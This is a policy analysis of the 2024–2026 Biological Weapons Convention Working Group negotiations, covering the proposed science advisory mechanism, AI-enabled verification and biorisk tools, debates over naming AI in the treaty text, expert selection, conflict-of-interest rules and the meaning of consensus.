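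Lentzos also wants states to agree on the purpose of verification before choosing tools for it. This order matters for AI because a system for checking whether declarations are accurate needs different data from one for finding a secret programme, and an algorithm cannot determine how much suspicion justifies an inspection. In August 2025, states had not agreed on these matters and were still debating what compliance meant and what level of confidence they needed.

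In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Miranda Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) describe the ideas for detecting weapons programmes with AI as "largely untested" and sometimes politically contentious. They looked for more routine uses. Pharmaceutical manufacturers and other regulated industries already use AI to detect anomalies and predict equipment failures. Similar software could help laboratory inspectors, who still compare inventories, access logs and equipment records largely by hand. It could also help exporters work out whether a product needs a licence, and help officials find inconsistencies in their country's BWC declaration before submitting it. As of March 2026, however, nobody had used AI for BWC reporting.

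A government could adopt these uses without waiting for consensus in Geneva, though they are less ambitious than detecting a hidden programme and would mainly improve the records of states that are trying to comply. Smith and colleagues also worry about accountability, confidentiality and unequal access. They recommend that states treat digital capacity as part of cooperation under Article X, which supports Nelson's case for computing access.

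UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held an event on practical tools on 21 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session. UNIDIR's *Applied science and technology tools for prevention, risk assessment and biorisk governance* (2026) lists speakers from RAND Europe, the World Health Organization (WHO), the University of Hamburg, VERTIC and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The tools were at very different stages (UNIDIR, 2026).

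| Tool | Purpose | Stage in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool | Helps governments and institutions find gaps in their controls and set priorities | Available |
| IBBIS's Common Mechanism and Global DNA Synthesis Map | Help DNA manufacturers screen orders for risky sequences | Available, with an open-source basis |
| RAND's Risk Index Observatory | Grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk | RAND is applying it to tools such as protein-design algorithms |
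| Pathway analysis by VERTIC and King's College London | Maps routes to a biological weapon and the signs that monitors might observe | Tested on hypothetical cases |
| VERIBIO | Uses AI to detect an unexpected bacterial strain in an industrial process | Early research |

VERIBIO, a project of two universities in Hamburg, is the only one of the five that UNIDIR describes as using AI for monitoring. Its researchers are training a model to recognise when a strain's "fingerprint" differs from what they expect, which might mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. They also want to protect the manufacturer's confidential information. If the method works, it could make living material easier to track and reduce companies' fear for their trade secrets, both old problems in biological verification. But an anomaly would only justify further questions, not prove a violation,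 and the method would cover only plants that agreed to monitoring.

RAND's index is meant to identify the AI tools with the most dangerous capabilities early, so that governments can avoid blanket restrictions on research. It could serve as a starting point for the science mechanism's review of AI, or help determine which tools need restricted access under Otim's framework. In the pathway analysis, researchers tested the treaty's existing declarations against hypothetical weapons programmes, without using AI, and found practical gaps in what the declarations would capture.

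### Whether states could agree on AI at all

Lewis doubts that governments will reach any international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, on 31 August 2026, he argued that an agreement would need a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow. He sees none today, because China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development and Russia's thinking is unclear. He considers the United Nations the wrong place to start because each additional participant makes agreement harder, and he warns that non-governmental participants could turn negotiations into seminars.

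Lewis also thinks AI changes less than many people fear, because the sophisticated weapons it makes easier to design remain unpredictable, hard to deliver and liable to infect the attacker. This is a good reason to doubt that most governments would use a contagious weapon, but it is less reassuring about a group that does not care whom it infects, or a government that wants a weapon only as a threat. Lewis also understates past use by limiting it to an attack on salad bars and one on a subway. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and someone sent anthrax through the American mail in 2001.

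NTI's article on the August session, published the next day, came closest to a reply. It argued for a larger role for non-governmental organisations but did not mention Lewis. NTI's own work is a partial answer on China. Chinese and American experts signed the forum's statement, and NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on how to test the biological capabilities of AI systems, with organisations from China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such technical cooperation does not require the political agreement that Lewis considers out of reach, but it does not bind governments.

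Lewis's objection applies most directly to Otim's framework, which would require many governments to accept common limits. A review of AI or a voluntary exercise would require much less of them, although a single government could still keep either out of the Working Group's report by objecting. Lewis suggests asking what governments need to add to existing agreements such as the BWC.

### Naming AI in the text

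Mentioning AI at all is open to dispute. Some delegations urged caution about paragraphs in the chair's August 2025 text that referred to particular technologies. They expected the text to become part of a Review Conference decision, with wording that would stay the same while science moved on, so they wanted it to be "technology-agnostic". Richard Guthrie added in a note that many analysts think the BWC has had broad coverage for five decades because it avoids naming technologies. The science section of the October draft refers only to "emerging and converging technologies".

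Two papers from a 2025 NTI competition on biosecurity disagree about whether the treaty's definition of biological weapons is adequate. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that new technologies are outpacing the 1972 wording and that states should expand the treaty to cover harm to infrastructure and threats that combine cyber and biological means. In *The INTENT Framework*, Clement Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue that the definition already works, because a ban based on purpose covers an AI-designed pathogen like any other. They think the real weakness is that intent is hard to prove. They propose grading facilities by their technical risks, oversight, negligence and transparency, and using the science mechanism to keep everyone's understanding of dangerous research up to date.

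Bijl and colleagues have the better argument on AI. The treaty's ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and amending its definition would reopen a text that has lasted well. But a sound definition does not specify what tests an AI company should run before it releases a model, or which companies a government should supervise. That is the best reason to mention AI, and guidance that states can revise is a better place to do so than the treaty's definitions.

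Making AI the first review theme answers most of the delegations' objection, because a theme directs the experts' work for a limited time and does not change what the treaty bans. Once the experts finished, the mechanism could move on, and the reference to AI would remain only as a record. In August 2025 Guthrie described AI's consequences as still emerging, which also makes the subject suitable for a review. States could weaken the objection further by putting the theme in a first work plan rather than in the mechanism's permanent rules. Nelson's proposed wording on codes of conduct and computing access answers the objection less well, because it would stay in the text after the technology had changed. A broader phrase such as "computational tools and those who develop them" would take longer to become outdated.

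Making AI the first theme would still give it priority over other subjects, and the mechanism will have little time. In August 2025 Guthrie reported that the mechanism's larger body would probably meet for only about a day a year. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR commentary of 25 November, Mariami Khotcholava (2026) argues that biological threats now extend across AI-enabled risks, agriculture and materiel, and that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range. A review of AI could cover some of this, since design tools can be applied to crop and livestock diseases as well as human ones. But it would be poorly suited to examining an attack with a familiar pathogen that needed no AI. States that want to review both AI and these other threats could choose the second theme at the same time as the first.

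## Richard Guthrie's reports and the negotiation of the science mechanism, 2024 to 2026

Richard Guthrie alone writes the BioWeapons Prevention Project's reports, which make up much of the public record of this negotiation, and he takes responsibility for their contents. Before a session or a new topic, he covers the background and the relevant working papers. He then reports on the proceedings, often the next morning. He puts his own comments in square brackets and his broader opinions in separate reflections, which he labels as personal.

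In December 2025, after President Trump proposed using AI for verification, Guthrie asked in CBW Events whether states would trust a shared AI system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. He also wondered whether secret information used to train it might leak.

Anyone can watch the plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations, online. Guthrie adds what he hears in corridor conversations and what he remembers of delegations' earlier statements. For example, he noticed that the United States had wanted states to endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2022 but would not accept a paragraph endorsing only those guidelines in December 2025. By August 2026 it wanted to delete the reference to them. He also links to successive drafts, which are not usually on the UN's document server.

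Guthrie's reports have gaps because some meetings were closed. When a small group negotiated the science text in August 2026, he could report what its facilitator told the plenary, but not which states had made concessions or what they received in return. In an open meeting in December 2025, Russia proposed or answered more amendments than any other delegation, but Guthrie wrote that he could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time.

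### From a halted conference to a nearly complete text

In 2024 many states hoped to create both mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025. The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, issued a draft decision for that conference on 8 December 2024. Much of its science text came from papers by the "friends of the chair", diplomats who assist him on particular topics. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia presented an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share, which was enough to stop the plan because the group decides by consensus. The group ended the session without trying to adopt a procedural report.

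Thirty-nine states then explained how they interpreted the mandate in a working paper. Guthrie reports that the vast majority of members disagreed with Russia. But the paper's sponsors were mostly European, so their sponsorship is not evidence of support in every region.

In August 2025 Meyer circulated a text on the group's seven topics and handled the two mechanisms separately. Most delegates who expressed a preference now accepted the hybrid model, and far fewer argued for a small committee or an open body alone. Many were frustrated by the slow pace. Guthrie thought this session was probably the last chance to call a special conference, because one called later would fall too close to the 2027 Review Conference to be worth holding.

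The Working Group was supposed to finish its work at the December 2025 session. Meyer discouraged general statements and took delegates through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph, but they had only reached page 21 when the session closed. The plenary never reached the annex on the science mechanism, which came last. Delegates agreed on about half of the text and adopted only a procedural report. Filippa Lentzos, in SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, attributes the lack of a substantive report to procedural deadlock. Guthrie's daily accounts point as much to slow drafting, caused in part by amendments that Iran repeatedly proposed without support from any other delegation.

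A dispute over the scope of science review also emerged that week. Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie replied in a note that if chemical weapons negotiators applied the same logic, work combining the two fields would fall outside both treaties.

The science mechanism received much more attention in February 2026. Delegations agreed on a Reporting Committee of "up to 25" members and decided that states' compulsory contributions would fund its experts. In August 2025, participants had asked whether members would remain independent if the shared budget did not cover their travel, and this decision could help address that concern. Temporary working groups could use a mix of compulsory and voluntary money. They would normally have 60 days' notice of a first meeting, but their members could agree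 to meet sooner.

Meyer opened the August 2026 session by talking about AI. He cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events, he told delegates that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges" as well as opportunities. He said the group's work mattered because it could help close the gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. Guthrie does not record him proposing that the text explicitly mention AI.

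At the start of the session, delegations refused in plenary to confirm some paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what the point of sending people to those talks had been, then moved most of the work into small groups. By Friday, the science group, led by Pakistan, had settled the wording on review topics, the reporting schedule and the composition of the Reporting Committee.

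### Who selects the experts

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a senior official chooses the members of the Scientific Advisory Board from states' nominations, after consulting the states. The scientific group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons works in a similar way. The BWC has no such official, so in August 2025 Meyer suggested that the president of the Review Conference make the selection. Nobody spoke against the idea, though some delegates worried about adding to the president's workload.

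Choosing a geographically balanced committee was another difficulty. The BWC still uses three regional groups from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One". Many delegations thought these groups would be a poor basis for selecting members, and most often suggested using the UN's five regional groups instead.

In its October 2025 draft, the BWC Working Group reduced the president's role to filling vacancies and left the appointments to the Review Conference, which would make them after consultations. By February 2026, support was growing for another version, in which the chair of the science mechanism would consult states and compile a list from their nominees, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package.

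Voting on the list as a package would discourage governments from rejecting individual scientists, but under consensus one state could still block the whole list. Guthrie also pointed out that the chair would have to compile the list before the Review Conference, but the mechanism would not exist until the conference created it. Many delegations also wanted to draw the committee from the Review Group, which would therefore have to exist first. He thought the first round needed a one-off arrangement.

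On 21 August 2026, delegations agreed on three paragraphs about the committee's composition. Guthrie's report on them describes how to fill a vacancy but not who compiles the list. Member states would meet "informally" to choose a replacement collectively, which avoids the cost of a formal meeting. In February they had considered letting the mechanism's chair choose or letting the expert's own government name a successor. Many delegations disliked the second option because it made the expert look like a national representative.

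### How often the mechanism reports

Under the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee would report to each annual Meeting of States Parties. Each Review Conference would also receive a wider study of what new science means for the treaty.

Some delegations wanted only the Review Conference to consider the mechanism's reports. The dispute was partly about power, because states disagree over whether the annual meeting can take substantive decisions or only the Review Conference can.

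On 19 August 2026 the science group reached a compromise. The Review Group would report to member states every year, and the Review Conference would consider a compilation covering five years. Governments would get timely advice, and the Review Conference would keep its formal role. The agreement does not settle what the annual meeting could do with a report beyond receiving it.

The compromise also routes reporting "through the Review Group". If that includes the committee's findings, the 25 specialists' advice would pass through a body with an expert from every interested state before reaching governments. This step could give the advice wider backing or create another opportunity to soften it.

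Guthrie's broader concern in February was that delegates were writing detailed reporting rules without agreeing how governments would use the reports. He warned that people new to science advice often imagine that officials simply ask a question and experts answer it. In practice, the wording of a question affects the answer, and experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about. Rules that are too strict could keep them from raising it.

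### When an expert hides a conflict of interest

The October draft would require the mechanism's experts to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake in a technology under review. In August 2026 delegates discussed what would happen if an expert concealed one. Some feared that the requirement would be ineffective without a penalty, and they asked whether the state that had nominated the expert should share the blame. They settled neither question, and Guthrie's later reports on the session do not mention an answer.

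Guthrie has made declarations of interest himself as a member of advisory committees. He argued in a note that experts take them seriously because a false one could damage their reputation and lose them future positions and funding. This is plausible for academics who depend on their standing among colleagues, but less convincing when the hidden interest involves the expert's own government, which might reward the omission as loyalty.

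Blaming the nominating state could give governments a reason to defend a compromised expert. It would be more practical to treat a concealed conflict of interest as grounds for removal and fill the vacancy through the new procedure. The October draft's replacement clauses cover members who cannot take part in the work, so they may not apply to someone who has hidden a conflict but can still take part.

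### Two meanings of consensus

Among scientists, "consensus" can mean broad agreement despite a few dissenters, while in diplomacy it means that nobody actively objects. If 24 members of the Reporting Committee judged a technique dangerous and one did not, scientists could reasonably call that a consensus, but under the diplomatic rule that one member could block the finding.

The October draft combines the two. Both standing bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". A dissenter could therefore record an objection without blocking the report, but could apparently still stop the committee from adopting it. In February 2026 many of the delegations calling for consensus reports accepted that a report might set out opposing opinions, in what Guthrie called a "some say this, some say that" format. Others feared that tight rules would hinder the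 experts.

UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026) announced a lunchtime event on these problems for 20 August, during the ninth session. UNIDIR organised the event with the Implementation Support Unit, using EU funding, and chose to focus on how an advisory body picks topics, reaches consensus and selects its members.

UNIDIR's account of the event presents the chemical weapons board as a useful model. The board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. Speakers also said that a final report can legitimately record dissent openly, and that doing so is often more useful to readers. A government deciding whether to regulate a technique may need to know that the experts disagreed and why. Another lesson, from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, was that its advice has an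 effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats, for instance in short briefs and informal conversations.

The event probably came too late to influence the size of the committee, which delegations had agreed in February. It was better timed to influence the debate over consensus, which was still open when the August session ended. Meyer had set that issue aside on the first day of the session because states' positions were too far apart.

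### How far the experts shaped the draft

The October 2025 draft has a good deal in common with the experts' designs, though negotiators have since revised it many times.

| Provision | October 2025 draft | Comparable expert proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | An open Review Group and a smaller committee | UNIDIR's 2021 hybrid, which the Trieste trial tested |
| Committee size | 25 | 20 in UNIDIR's hybrid |
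| Annual meetings | Four days for the Review Group, six for the committee | One week for the open meeting, three days for the committee |
| New staff for science review | Three posts | One post in UNIDIR's costing |
| Disagreement | Reports include minority views | Forman and colleagues would also record dissent, without giving nationalities |
| Topics | The Review Conference sets broad themes, and the annual meeting may assign topics within them | Forman and colleagues would let states send questions at any time |

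The similarity is greatest in the overall structure, but this does not prove that negotiators took it from UNIDIR. States had been proposing small committees and open bodies for years, and joining the two is an obvious compromise. According to Guthrie, delegates discussing the mechanism in August 2023 most often mentioned papers by the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. Russia submitted another paper, on the mechanism's basic principles, in August 2025.

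There is better evidence for the influence of existing advisory boards. Guthrie reports that Meyer's August 2025 proposal for selecting the committee was based on the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties, and that his outline of the mechanism's reporting powers was based on the chemical weapons board. Experts may have helped make those boards familiar to diplomats. For example, UNIDIR studied the chemical weapons board in 2021. But a negotiator could also have learned about it from colleagues who work on chemical weapons.

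The International Science Council's group had the most direct way to influence the text, through its discussions with Meyer's science diplomats, but it joined too late to affect more than the details. Some of the group's more distinctive ideas, including scoring topics and recording dissent without naming nationalities, do not appear in the mechanism's October terms of reference. Guthrie's accounts of the 2026 negotiations do not mention the proposal from UNIDIR's November 2025 panel to make AI the first review theme.

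Guthrie's reports from August 2025 to August 2026 do not credit any paragraph on the science mechanism to an outside expert's paper. This is only weak evidence that experts lacked influence, because much of the drafting happened in private and diplomats rarely say where they found an idea. The experts most likely helped to make the hybrid familiar and workable, while states bargained among themselves over who would control it. Showing more influence than that would require an acknowledgement from a negotiator, or distinctive wording from an expert's paper that entered a draft soon after the paper was published.

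### The text before the final session

The Implementation Support Unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the draft report had been agreed, formally or informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. The comparable figure in February was about 75 per cent. On 27 August the Unit circulated a version with all the session's changes.

This percentage measures the amount of text, not how hard the rest will be to settle. It also includes paragraphs that only informal meetings had accepted, and the first day in August showed that delegations could still reject those in plenary. Several important disputes remained:

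- **Consensus.** States had not agreed what role it should play in the new bodies.
- **The annual meeting.** Its powers affect how much the science mechanism could do between Review Conferences.
- **The mechanism's leadership.** The paragraph on appointing the chair and vice-chairs still had two disputed passages, one of them about consensus.
- **Sanctions and export controls.** Delegations had agreed one paragraph on restrictions but not all of its details.
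- **The cooperation fund.** The United States objected to contributions from outside the treaty's membership. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to pay into the fund itself if the EU could not.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, spoke on his last working day in Geneva. He remained optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He meant that states would lose the Working Group as well as its text, and would be back where they were in 2021, before they agreed to create the group.

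Guthrie also worried about what would follow a failure. He doubted that the 2027 Review Conference could achieve much, because many states would not want to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing. He noted that negotiators often leave their final compromises until time is nearly up, although other talks have collapsed because too much remained for the last few days. Even an agreed text could be slow to take effect. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of it into practice immediately. Otherwise, some measures could wait until the following conference in 2032.

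UNODA assigned the tenth session to the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva headquarters. This could be a small disadvantage, since Guthrie thought the small groups worked better in August than they would have in the Tempus Building because there were meeting rooms near the August venue.

On 7 December, the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Working Group by video. He warned delegates that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*) and that AI could greatly increase the danger. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he also pointed to the gaps the Working Group was meant to address, including the lack of a permanent science body. Delegations had until Friday to agree on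 the remaining text.
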